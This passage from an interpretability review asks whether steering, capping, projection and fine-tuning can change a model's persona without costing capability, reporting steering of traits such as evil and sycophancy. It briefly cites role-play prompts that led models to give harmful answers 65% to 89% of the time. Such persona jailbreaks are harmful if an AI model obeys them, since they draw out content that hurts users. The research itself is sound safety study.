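Both remedies limited the trait, but only the one that disturbed the activations during the test lowered the scores, which suggests that the disturbance caused the drop. But the two remedies produce models with different weights, and preventing a trait differs from removing it. The original models lacked these traits and did well on MMLU, which already showed that a model could have the skill without the trait. The result doesn't show that a trait already in the weights can be removed without harming the model's capabilities.

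### Keeping the model in its default role

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, intervened only when a model strayed from its usual role. To map the roles a model could play, they first listed 275, from consultant and debugger to ghost and hive, and had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each role under five system prompts. Another language model checked whether each answer was in character. They then averaged the activations over each role's answers to get a vector for that role.

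The first principal component of these vectors runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as evaluators and consultants. The roles have much the same positions along it in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default assistant is almost at the professional end of this component, but far from the ends of the other leading components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in the default role minus the average across the fully played roles.

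Steering along the axis can change which character the model plays. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. But the axis measures distance from the default role, not the content of a viewpoint. "Angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the model gave more harmful answers when playing the demon.

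To keep a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a threshold. If τ is 5 and an activation's projection on the axis is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and brings the projection up to 5. Ordinary steering would add the same vector in both cases.

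They capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They tested for harm with 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, 65% to 89% of these prompts produced harmful answers, depending on the model. Capping cut that rate by nearly 60%, so roughly a quarter to a little over a third of the prompts still produced harmful answers.

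Lu and colleagues report that this did not reduce performance on any of four kinds of ability they set out to protect:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions, such as a word limit | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge, in a harder version of MMLU | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

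Raj's average loss of about 10 points came from 64 questions. A loss that large should have been obvious in the arithmetic test, because with 1,000 questions a 95% confidence interval would extend only about 3 points either way, even if capping changed the outcome on a fifth of them.

One reason for caution is that Lu and colleagues tried several depths, widths and thresholds, and report results for the best setting on the same tests they used to choose it. They also ranked the settings by the summed change across the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another.

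A bigger problem is that capping had little to correct on the benchmarks, as with Siu and colleagues' conditional steering. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and bounded tasks keep the model in the assistant role even without capping. The threshold was close to the average projection for ordinary assistant responses, so capping probably did act on many of them, but only weakly. The result shows that a model can be held in its default perspective with little loss of capability, but it shows little about how much capability would be lost by moving the model to another perspective. A better test would be to give GSM8K to a model playing a bard, with and without capping. If capping turned the bard back into an assistant and the score stayed the same, the change of perspective would not have affected the model's arithmetic.

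### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues narrowed the intervention by looking for the components that produce the trait. They suspected that a vector extracted from the residual stream, where the outputs of all earlier layers mix, includes information unrelated to the trait, and that steering amplifies this information too.

They studied six traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and "loser" (chronic helplessness). For each trait, they extracted a vector before and after every attention block and MLP block. The vector in the residual stream changed direction sharply after one attention block, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and kept roughly the same direction afterwards. Steering the output of that block strengthened the trait a lot, while steering the outputs of MLP blocks had very little effect.

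An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the block's trait vector v is the sum of one vector v_i per head. Izawa and colleagues scored each head by the dot product v_i·v. These scores add up to ‖v‖², so each one measures the head's share of the block's vector. In each model, the same three heads scored highly for all six traits.

They then compared steering these three heads with steering the whole attention output or the residual stream. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They varied the steering strength at each site and calculated how high the average trait score could get while coherence stayed at 80 or above. This is close to the comparison needed to test the argument, because a site would not score higher just because steering it changed the model less.

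For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads reached 60.7, compared with 28.9 for the whole attention output and 17.8 for the residual stream after the MLP. The heads did best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to strengthen evil, sycophancy and hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream just after the attention block reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

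Much of the incoherence therefore comes from where researchers usually add the vector. However, the judge's definition of coherence includes an absence of hallucinations, so a model that hallucinates can hardly count as coherent. Two responses with the same trait score also may not reflect the same change in the model. Izawa and colleagues say that the heads mainly adjust style, and a model can sound more passionate without changing its view of anything.

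Coherence and capability are also separate measures. When Izawa and colleagues steered the residual stream, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. That left little room for steering the heads to do better. The scores may have been stable because only the response tokens were steered, so the model read each question without interference, and because answering took very little text. Anthropic did see MMLU scores fall, but in models it had fine-tuned to have the traits.

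Steering the heads did the least damage overall, as measured by MMLU, perplexity and IFEval, when the aim was to suppress a trait or to strengthen humour, passion or helplessness. When the aim was to strengthen the harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage to MMLU and IFEval scores. Izawa and colleagues take this as a sign that harmful behaviour partly shares circuits with factual reasoning and instruction following. Alternatively, these heads may not be the main source of harmful behaviour, so they have to be steered harder to produce it.

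### Whether the three heads show component separation

Showing that a trait and capabilities depend on separate components requires a double dissociation: removing some components must weaken the trait but not the capabilities, and removing others must do the reverse. Izawa and colleagues tested the first half. They used system prompts to induce a trait in Qwen, then zeroed the output of the high-scoring heads in layer 20, followed by those in layers 15 and 19. The trait score dropped sharply, while removing random heads caused no such drop. Coherence and MMLU scores held steady, as did IFEval scores while they removed heads from the first two of these layers.

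They did not run the reverse test, which would be to disable the heads that a task depends on and check that the persona remains. The steady MMLU score is also poor evidence that removing the heads did no harm, because they had already found that MMLU can stay level while a model's writing collapses. A test that needs several steps of working, such as GSM8K, would have been more convincing.

The heads' role is also unclear. The trait came from the system prompt, so removing the heads may have stopped the prompt's instructions from affecting the response. In that case, the heads transmit the persona but do not store it.

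The pattern is less clear-cut in larger models, as Izawa and colleagues found heads of this kind in several layers of Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found a better place to intervene and some evidence that those models handle style separately from knowledge.

### Removing a persona by projection

A researcher can remove a property from an activation x instead of adding one. If w is a unit vector in the property's direction, then x − (w·x)w has no component along w. The size of the change depends on how much of the property was in x.

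Removing one direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to find the property again. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deals with this by repetition. The researcher trains a probe, projects out its direction w using

P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖²,

trains a new probe on what is left, and continues until the probes do no better than chance.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, applied this to Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five of their six personas are styles: using emoji, writing in capitals, answering in Chinese, sounding frustrated and refusing to answer. The sixth, responding as an Indian assistant would, is the closest to a perspective. They ran 350 maths problems with and without each persona instruction and averaged the activations over the whole prompt, including the instruction, so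 the probes may partly be detecting words such as "emoji". At layer 20, the procedure removed 18 to 23 directions per persona in Llama and 26 to 36 in Qwen.

The removed part of an activation is h_persona and the rest is h_content. Malik and ElSherief then set

h̃ = h_content + β h_persona.

According to this formula, β = 1 leaves the model unchanged, 0 removes the persona and −1 reverses it. But one of the paper's tables labels 0 as the baseline, which would make −1 a complete removal. Setting β to −1 in Llama lowered the emoji score by 54% and the Indian-culture score by 79%, whereas a difference-of-means vector lowered the emoji score by 17% and hardly affected the Indian-culture score.

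They also tested how well each method carried over from maths problems to other tasks, and how it affected the quality of the answers (scored from 0 to 1).

| Persona and new task | Task score, projection | Task score, difference of means | Range of control, projection | Range of control, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, general instructions | −0.006 | −0.034 | −77% | +38% |
| Chinese, GSM8K | −0.014 | −0.128 | −15% | +100% |
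| Refusal, harmful requests | −0.038 | −0.167 | +163% | −41% |

The projection reduced performance less than the vector did on every task, but in the first two rows its effect on the persona also weakened, while the vector's strengthened. A rough calculation, assuming the starting ranges measured in Llama on maths problems, suggests that the projection could still move the emoji score by about 29 percentage points on the new task, and the vector by about 64. For Chinese, the figures are about 43 and 104. The projection may therefore have reduced performance less partly because it changed the persona less. In the last row, the task score measures how well the model fulfils the request, so any change in refusals will change the score.

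Llama's maths scores hardly changed when Malik and ElSherief varied its emoji persona, but the scores were low to begin with, at about 0.26. The researchers limited answers to 150 tokens, which is short for competition mathematics.

### What linear removal requires and what it leaves

Removing 20 or 30 directions is more than is needed to prevent a linear probe from detecting a property. The theory comes from LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe can beat a constant guess only if the two groups have different mean activations. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so if the two means are the same, the average outputs are too. Under any convex loss (such as the one logistic regression uses), the probe then does no better than giving every example that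 same average.

It is therefore enough to make the two means equal, and LEACE does this with the smallest possible mean squared change to the activations. If δ is the difference of means, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and μ their overall mean, then

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

LEACE uses a linear probe's measurement of the property as the fraction of the difference of means to subtract. It therefore measures the property along a different direction from the one it subtracts along.

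In the earlier example of partisan tweets, each activation was (s + t, t), where s is the party and t the topic, and the best probe was (1, −1). LEACE uses the probe to read s and subtracts it from the first coordinate, which leaves (t, t) and so removes the party but keeps the topic. INLP instead deletes the probe's own direction, and what remains is proportional to s + 2t. This still contains some information about party, so a second round deletes it too, leaving nothing. The model would then fail at a task that needs the topic, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the task depends on party.

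Something similar may happen in real models. After 22 rounds of INLP on the emoji persona in Llama, the deleted directions contained only 90% of the squared length of the difference of means. INLP had removed many directions without fully removing the one that LEACE would have started with.

Neither method removes all information about the persona. When Malik and ElSherief trained new probes on Llama's supposedly persona-free activations, linear probes were right 49% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance, but small neural networks were right 63% to 77% of the time and another type of non-linear probe 73% to 79%. For example, if activations without the persona are always 0, and activations with it are −1 or 1 equally often, both groups have a mean of 0, but squaring the activations distinguishes them.

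The later layers of a transformer are non-linear, so the model might still use persona information that remains after a linear removal. If the model can still do arithmetic after the removal, that could mean that arithmetic does not depend on the persona, or that enough of the persona remains to support it.

### Why a straight line can leave the usual range

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, but the activations a model normally produces may not lie along straight lines. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues studied this in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with the days in order.

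If the loop were a perfect circle, two days three steps apart would be separated by about 154 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line between them would lie only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge. Ordinary activations don't occur there, so the later layers haven't been trained to handle activations in that region.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations and steered along it. They call this manifold steering (a manifold is a curve, a surface or its equivalent in more dimensions). To go from h₀ to h₁, straight steering replaces the activation with

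(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

as t goes from 0 to 1. Manifold steering uses s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁), where u₀ and u₁ are the positions of the endpoints along the curve and s turns a position into an activation.

The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers measured how far the model's output probabilities strayed from those it normally produces and added this up over each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. Averaged over weekdays, months, letters and ages, the total was 2.8 times smaller along the curve.

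The two paths start and end at the same activations, so they produce the same outputs at the end, and following the curve helps only in between. That could still matter for ordinary steering, which adds a multiple of a vector without a known endpoint on the curve, so it may well stop at unusual activations.

In a second experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues had a model learn an arrangement of words on a 5 × 5 grid from its prompt alone. They fitted a curved surface to the activations, and by moving along it they could change the row while keeping the column, or the reverse. Steering in a straight line didn't allow this orderly control. Two properties can therefore look entangled under straight-line steering but be separable along a curved surface that fits the activations.

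None of these tasks involves a persona, and the experiments did not include capability benchmarks. Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether traits such as sycophancy have this kind of geometry remains to be tested. Their method also relies on knowing the order of a concept's values. Political ideology would be a good candidate, because DW-NOMINATE scores put lawmakers in order. A researcher could fit a curve through the average activations for each lawmaker, then compare MMLU and GSM8K scores at points along the curve with scores at points along a straight line. The comparison would use points where the model's essays are equally conservative.

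### Which comparisons hold the effect constant

| Study | More precise method | Equal effect? | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Steering during training | Both methods limited the trait, in models with different weights | MMLU |
| Lu and colleagues | Capping | No, the main comparison is with an unsteered model | Four benchmarks |
| Izawa and colleagues | Steering three heads | Nearly, by comparing trait scores over the same range of coherence | Coherence |
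| Malik and ElSherief | Projection | No, and the projection probably did less on two of three new tasks | Task scores |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Manifold steering | Same endpoints, different paths | Distance from normal outputs |

In the fairest comparison, Izawa and colleagues found that steering the residual stream causes much more incoherence than necessary for most of the traits they tested. The same is plausibly true of benchmark losses, but no comparison in the table establishes this. The studies with good capability tests didn't match the interventions' effects, and the study that came closest to matching them measured coherence instead.

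Raj's capability budgets could fill this gap. A researcher could steer a trait through the three heads and, separately, through the residual stream, then compare the largest change in the trait that each method produces without losing more than 3 points on GSM8K. If steering the heads produced a much larger change, part of the arithmetic loss that Raj measured was probably avoidable.

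## What changes inside a model told to adopt a viewpoint

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations from outside, and this disturbance itself causes some of the loss in capability. Prompting avoids this problem. When a user tells a model to answer as a conservative, the model's own computation changes its activations, and the result is the kind of state that its later layers normally process. If a viewpoint and a skill are linked inside the model, prompting should show the link more clearly than steering can.

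### A shift or a rearrangement

A persona could change a model's activations in two ways. It could add the same vector p to every activation, so that the activation for a word w changes from h(w) to h(w) + p. Anthropic's persona vectors fit this description, since researchers add or subtract them regardless of what the model is writing about. The persona could instead change how concepts relate to one another, so that "liberal" moves closer to "good" while "lawyer" stays next to "attorney".

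These possibilities make different predictions about the differences between words. A shift cancels when a researcher subtracts one word from another:

(h(w₁) + p) − (h(w₂) + p) = h(w₁) − h(w₂).

Semantic axes are averages of differences between representations, for example "good" minus "bad". If a persona only adds the same vector to every representation, the axes and the angles between them stay the same.

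Adopting a persona can change the angles between directions in a model's activations. Suppose a word's activation has a political coordinate x, positive for liberal words, and an evaluative coordinate y, positive for good ones. A liberal persona might add 0.4x to y, which moves liberal words towards "good" and conservative words towards "bad". The liberal–conservative axis then tilts from (1, 0) to (1, 0.4), while the good–bad axis stays at (0, 1). The cosine between the two axes rises from 0 to 0.37. A conservative persona that subtracts 0.4x from y would instead lower it to −0.37.

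This rearrangement loses no information, because subtracting 0.4x from y restores the original activation. A skill that depends only on z would be unaffected, but one that depends on y could change, because a later layer that reads y directly will get a different value under each persona.

Both pictures can also be true of one model, at different layers. In the earlier toy example with the output c(1 + p), adding to p changed the effect of c because a later step multiplied them. So even if a persona's axes are rearranged late in a model, a single vector added early enough might still produce the same persona.

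### Political personas in eight models

Kozlowski and colleagues tested the second picture by asking models about common words under four system prompts: an empty one, "Respond as a helpful AI assistant", and the one-sentence liberal and conservative personas. They put each of 9,493 words into five short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activations at each prompt's final token, taken three-quarters of the way through the model's layers. They then built 33 semantic axes separately for each system prompt.

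In Llama 3.1 8B, words nearer a persona's own side also tended to be nearer "good", with correlations of 0.75 and 0.79. Under the assistant prompt, this association was weak (0.21). The personas' opposing patterns appeared about halfway through the model's layers and strengthened from there.

The axes themselves also moved, which a pure shift could not have caused:

| Cosine of "liberal" with | "us" | "good" | "successful" | "strong" | "wise" |
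|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal persona | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Conservative persona | −0.48 | −0.47 | −0.45 | −0.46 | −0.37 |

With no system prompt, all five cosines were between −0.03 and 0.10. The cosines are smaller than the correlations between word positions, but the two are consistent. In the toy example, if x and y vary equally and independently across words, a cosine of 0.37 between the axes corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 between the words' positions. The correlation is higher because the words move towards "good" and the political axis tilts the same way.

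Other axes changed less. Under the liberal persona, "collective" aligned with "strong" (0.35) and "good" (0.29), but under the conservative persona it was almost perpendicular to both. "Hard" (as opposed to "soft") aligned with "conservative" at 0.39 under the conservative persona and only 0.08 under the liberal one.

The other seven models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Ministral families, ranged from 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the cosines under the conservative persona from those under the liberal persona, which gave 528 differences, one for each pair of axes. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. They also correlated, at 0.64 on average, with the differences between two much simpler word models, one trained on liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails and the other on conservative ones. The personas therefore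 seem to reproduce associations found in partisan writing rather than a quirk of one model.

### How much of the space moves

Kozlowski and colleagues say that the two personas' representation spaces "remain highly similar overall", so they analysed the differences between them instead of the raw geometry. For example, "kind–cruel" stays close to "good–bad" under either persona. A correlation of 0.84 between these differences in two models does not measure how large the differences are, since halving all of them in one model would leave it unchanged.

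Across all 528 pairs of axes in Llama 3.1 8B, switching personas changed the cosine by a modest 0.099 on average. When the researchers averaged activations over the user's whole message instead of taking the final token, the change was 0.048, so the persona's effect is stronger just before the model answers. The pattern of differences was similar in both measurements (a correlation of 0.95).

Another experiment suggests how a large shift and a smaller rearrangement can occur together. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave three language models and three vision-language models the same texts or images under different instructions. One instruction might ask for a story's topic and another for the emotion it expresses. They then looked for the simplest mathematical map that would turn the activations under one instruction into those under the other,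 fitting each map on some items and testing it on the rest.

The simplest map adds the same vector to every activation. A more flexible one can also rotate and scale the whole set of activations. An affine map can also mix coordinates, as the liberal persona in the toy example mixes x into y. Adding a vector explained the largest share of the change in activations, but it leaves the distances between stories unchanged, so it cannot bring two joyful stories about different topics closer together. The affine map was the simplest one that came close to reproducing how the second instruction grouped the items, and a non-linear map did only somewhat better.

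Cheng and Kriegeskorte also replaced the activation at the prompt's last token, in a single layer, with its mapped version. A shift alone moved the model's answers substantially towards the second instruction. Each more flexible map made the answers more relevant to that instruction and more often correct.

The instructions tested were tasks rather than personas, so the proportions may differ for a political viewpoint. If they are similar, a steering vector reproduces the largest part of a prompt's effect but omits the accompanying rearrangement. Some of the capability lost in steering could come from this omission, in which case a prompt that produces the same viewpoint should reduce capability less.

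### Steering a model that is already in a role

The rearranged axes also predict how a model responds to steering. Kozlowski and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along one axis, such as soft–hard, while asking it which end of another axis, such as good–bad, it associated more with a given word. They steered at the final token of the prompt with a strength of 0.33 and measured how much the odds of the two answers changed, averaging over 1,000 words for each of 1,056 combinations of axes.

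| Correlation between cosines and side effects | Steered under the liberal persona | Steered under the conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines from the same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Cosines from the helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Cosines from the opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

A persona's own cosines predicted its side effects best. The opposite persona's cosines also predicted them fairly well, as we would expect if most of the space stays the same. The differences between the two personas' cosines predicted the differences between their side effects, with a correlation of 0.69.

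These correlations are much higher than the 0.29 that Raj found between behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal. One likely reason is that Kozlowski and colleagues steered and measured word meanings at the token from which the model produces its one-word answer. The behaviours Raj studied are more complicated, so a cosine may predict their side effects less well.

Trait directions depend on the role too. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that the same trait had a different representation in each. Noise in estimating the vectors would not explain these differences, which were consistent across traits and personas and corresponded to differences in how steering changed the model's behaviour and in how well probes worked.

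Raj measured how much each steering vector reduced the capabilities of a model playing its default role. The same vector might reduce them more or less in a model playing a senator, and it might not even change the same trait. To find out whether a viewpoint and a skill are causally separate, a researcher would need to repeat the measurement under several personas.

### Whether truth moves with the persona

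None of the 33 axes represents a skill, and Kozlowski and colleagues did not run a task benchmark. They did test whether a probe could still distinguish true statements from false ones, which was the closest they came to measuring something that capability depends on.

The researchers trained truth probes with no system prompt on uncontroversial claims based on Wikipedia articles, such as whether *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film. One probe used all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream, another used eight sparse-autoencoder features, and a third was built from the representations of words such as "accurate" and "untrue". The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on 1,840 new statements. They stayed accurate under both personas, except that the eight-feature probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona. The other probes' accuracy shows that the model still distinguished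 truth from falsehood under that persona, although those eight features tracked the distinction less well.

The results were very different for disputed claims. The researchers wrote 360 statements on 12 topics such as election integrity and climate change. They expected liberals to endorse half of the statements and conservatives to endorse the other half. For the liberal statements, the probe reading the full residual stream gave a median probability of truth of 86% with no system prompt and 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, their median was well below 50% for all three probes. The conservative statements were rated more likely to be true under the conservative persona than under the liberal one.

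The outputs of morality probes changed even more. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability the probes gave for "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. The probes' accuracy stayed high on ordinary actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill.

The effect appears on claims where the two personas disagree and is largely absent where they agree. A shift in one direction can't explain this pattern, because it would move all the statements the same way along the probe. The personas agree on the answers to most benchmark questions, so these results give no sign that a political persona disturbs what a model needs for arithmetic or chemistry. However, finding a distinction with a probe doesn't show that the model will answer correctly.

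Sturgeon and colleagues found smaller changes when they prompted models to play historical characters. Llama 3.3 70B answered as the character every time it was asked about its name, birthplace or era. Yet the truth probe still scored false claims that the character would have believed close to other false claims. The prompt lowered the scores of both kinds of claim, but lowered those of the believed claims less. This difference appeared for all 15 characters, so the persona had an effect, though one far too small for the probe to place the believed claims among the true ones.

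The type of statement may explain the difference between the two studies, since the aether is a settled scientific question while partisans still argue about elections. Where the researchers read the activations may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues read them at the end of the statement. Kozlowski and colleagues read them at the end of the whole prompt, just before the reply, where they found the persona's influence to be greatest. A model could represent a claim as false while processing it and then, just before answering, represent what its character would say.

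### Whether the answer depends on the truth direction

A probe's reading can change with the persona without influencing what the model says. Ghosh (2026) tested this in a LessWrong forum post, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, by removing the truth directions. When prompted to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models affirmed 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona, and their truth-probe readings shifted to match.

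Removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model affirmed 5% of the false beliefs without the persona and 65% with it, a 13% reduction in the effect would still leave it affirming about 57%. Ghosh then trained a truth probe at the position where the model produces its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but the probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. Most of that effect therefore seems to come from other changes inside the model.

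Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less so about the mechanism. The results cover only linear probes, and a linear method can leave information behind for later layers to use, as with Malik and ElSherief's persona removal. If that happened here, the truth directions would look less important than they are.

If Ghosh is right, truth probes are a poor guide to what a persona does to a model's knowledge. A probe's reading could shift without the model losing a fact, or stay the same when the model can no longer use the fact in its answer. Sturgeon and colleagues offer some independent evidence that a persona affects answers by a route separate from the truth direction. They trained a second probe to tell which false claims a character would endorse, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (a cosine of −0.003). But two random directions in a model of that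 size would also be nearly perpendicular, so the angle alone is weak evidence.

### Lost ability or answering in character

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the model can still do everything it could before once the prompt is removed. At most, the persona stops the model from using an ability while the prompt is in place. The model might also be able to find the right answer but give a wrong one because the character it is playing would.

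*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that personas affect accuracy. Shashank Gupta and colleagues gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 reasoning datasets. The personas specified race, gender, religion, disability or politics, and included a lifelong Democrat and a lifelong Republican. None of these traits justifies worse reasoning, but ChatGPT-3.5 showed a bias against 80% of the personas, and its scores on some datasets fell by more than 70%. GPT-4 Turbo showed a bias against 42%.

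Some of ChatGPT-3.5's errors came from declining to answer, on the grounds that the kind of person it was playing could not answer a question that needed mathematics. In these cases the model was acting out a stereotype, which tells us little about whether it could still have done the mathematics. These models are three years old, so the size of the effect may be different in current ones.

By contrast, Sprejer and colleagues more recently found that prompts for behaviours such as humour and concision slightly raised average MMLU accuracy in both models. With 171 questions, the gains amount to two to four more correct answers, so the prompts do not seem to have made a clear difference. Most of the behaviours, though, were writing styles rather than viewpoints.

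An overall score can't separate a lost ability from a role. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of a four-option test right, and 60 of the 100 questions are ones that a Victorian naturalist could answer. A model playing the naturalist might still get 80% of those right and guess on the rest, for a total of 58%. A persona that made the model worse at everything could also bring its score down to 58%. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to sort the questions by what the character would know:

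| Questions | Staying in character | Lost ability |
|---|---|---|
| The character would know the answer | No change | Score falls |
| The character could not know the answer | Score falls, possibly below chance | Score falls, at worst to about chance |

To score well below chance, a model must have some information about which answer is right, unless one of the wrong options is what the character would have believed. The model could then choose that option without having any information about the modern answer. Abstentions should be counted separately, because a model that declines to answer may still be able to answer correctly.

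Sturgeon and colleagues sorted statements in much this way, but to study truth probes rather than benchmark scores. One category was claims that are true today but that the character would have rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin. If prompting made a model lose modern knowledge, the probe should score these claims as less true under the persona than modern claims the character would have accepted. They found no significant sign of this with prompts. The prompted model seems to deny modern facts while still representing them as true, as we would expect if it is staying in character. However, Ghosh's results make the probe less reliable as evidence.

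A model playing a character also tends to abandon the character's errors when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues had models assert a false claim in character, then replied that many experts disagreed. Even a Llama 3.3 70B that they had fine-tuned on in-character answers stood by the claim only 14% of the time, and prompted models did so less often. In one example, a fine-tuned model playing Darwin asserted that the aether carries light. When challenged, it stayed in character but gave up the claim, saying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

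Roles don't always override the model's usual answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B directly about disputed claims, it rarely denied climate change, even under the conservative persona. A benchmark score that stays level under a persona could therefore mean that the persona leaves the skill intact, or that the model has not fully adopted the persona. A test of whether perspective can be separated from capability needs to measure how fully the model adopted the persona as well as how it scored.

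Political personas would make a cleaner test than historical ones, because liberals and conservatives have no in-character reason to disagree about algebra. A researcher could run all of MMLU under Kozlowski and colleagues' prompts and set aside the questions on disputed subjects. If switching personas changed whether the model was right on 5% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. That is narrow enough to detect a loss well below the smallest of Raj's capability budgets.

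## What fine-tuning and weight changes show

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples. Training adjusts whichever weights make the examples more likely, so it can change a perspective in any way the network allows. A steering experiment, by contrast, tests only the direction the researcher extracted, and its side effects may come from flaws in that direction.

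The drawback of fine-tuning is that its side effects are harder to explain. Training on conservative essays also teaches a model their topics, style and typical length, and narrow training of any kind can erode other skills. A capability loss after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the perspective and the skill are linked. A stable capability score is stronger evidence that the two can be separated, as long as the perspective clearly changed.

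### What a weight change can do that a vector cannot

*Why Steering Works* (2026) puts steering and weight changes into one formula. Part of a layer with weights W and bias b turns an input h into Wh + b. With m as the strength of the intervention, the output becomes

steering: Wh + b + mΔb

weight change: Wh + b + m(ΔW h + Δb).

Steering adds the same vector whatever the input, while a weight change adds a vector that depends on h. The simplest weight change is a rank-one matrix, ΔW = acᵀ, which adds (c·h)a. It pushes the output along a, by an amount that depends on the input's projection onto c. (LoRA, a cheap and common form of fine-tuning, limits ΔW to a sum of a few such terms.)

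Suppose c·h is 1 for political questions and 0 for arithmetic problems. The edit then changes the model's political answers but not its arithmetic, even if arithmetic depends on the direction a. Steering along a would disturb both. A weight change can therefore separate two properties that a steering vector would change together. But the arithmetic score might be stable only because the edit did nothing during the arithmetic test, which was also the problem with conditional steering.

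The effect of steering also depends on where in the model it happens. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that steering after an MLP block can reproduce the effect of small changes to the block's output weights, but steering the block's input cannot.

### Subtracting one trained model from another

Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed contrastive weight steering in 2025. The researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on responses that show a trait and another copy on responses that show its opposite, then computes

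θ_new = θ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻),

where θ is the original model's weights, θ⁺ and θ⁻ are the weights of the two copies, and k sets the strength. A negative k suppresses the trait. Any change that both rounds of training made, such as a shift towards a certain answer length, cancels in the subtraction, much as shared content does in contrastive extraction.

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared this method with activation steering and with their own method, which turns a steering vector into a rank-one weight edit without training. They tested the methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the traits evil, hallucination and sycophancy. GPT-4.1-mini rated each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that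 kept coherence at 70 or above, without considering benchmark scores.

The table gives the trait score followed by accuracy on GSM8K. Without any intervention, Llama scored 77.1% on GSM8K and Qwen 78.5%.

| Model and trait | Activation steering | Weight arithmetic | Training-free edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 14, 75.8% | 91, 74.5% | 63, 76.4% |
| Llama, hallucination | 62, 73.1% | 99, 36.1% | 99, 73.4% |
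| Llama, sycophancy | 64, 75.4% | 87, 77.4% | 95, 74.5% |
| Qwen, evil | 9, 78.3% | 66, 76.7% | 62, 79.5% |
| Qwen, hallucination | 89, 71.6% | 100, 63.8% | 100, 74.2% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 90, 75.7% | 91, 63.8% | 90, 77.5% |

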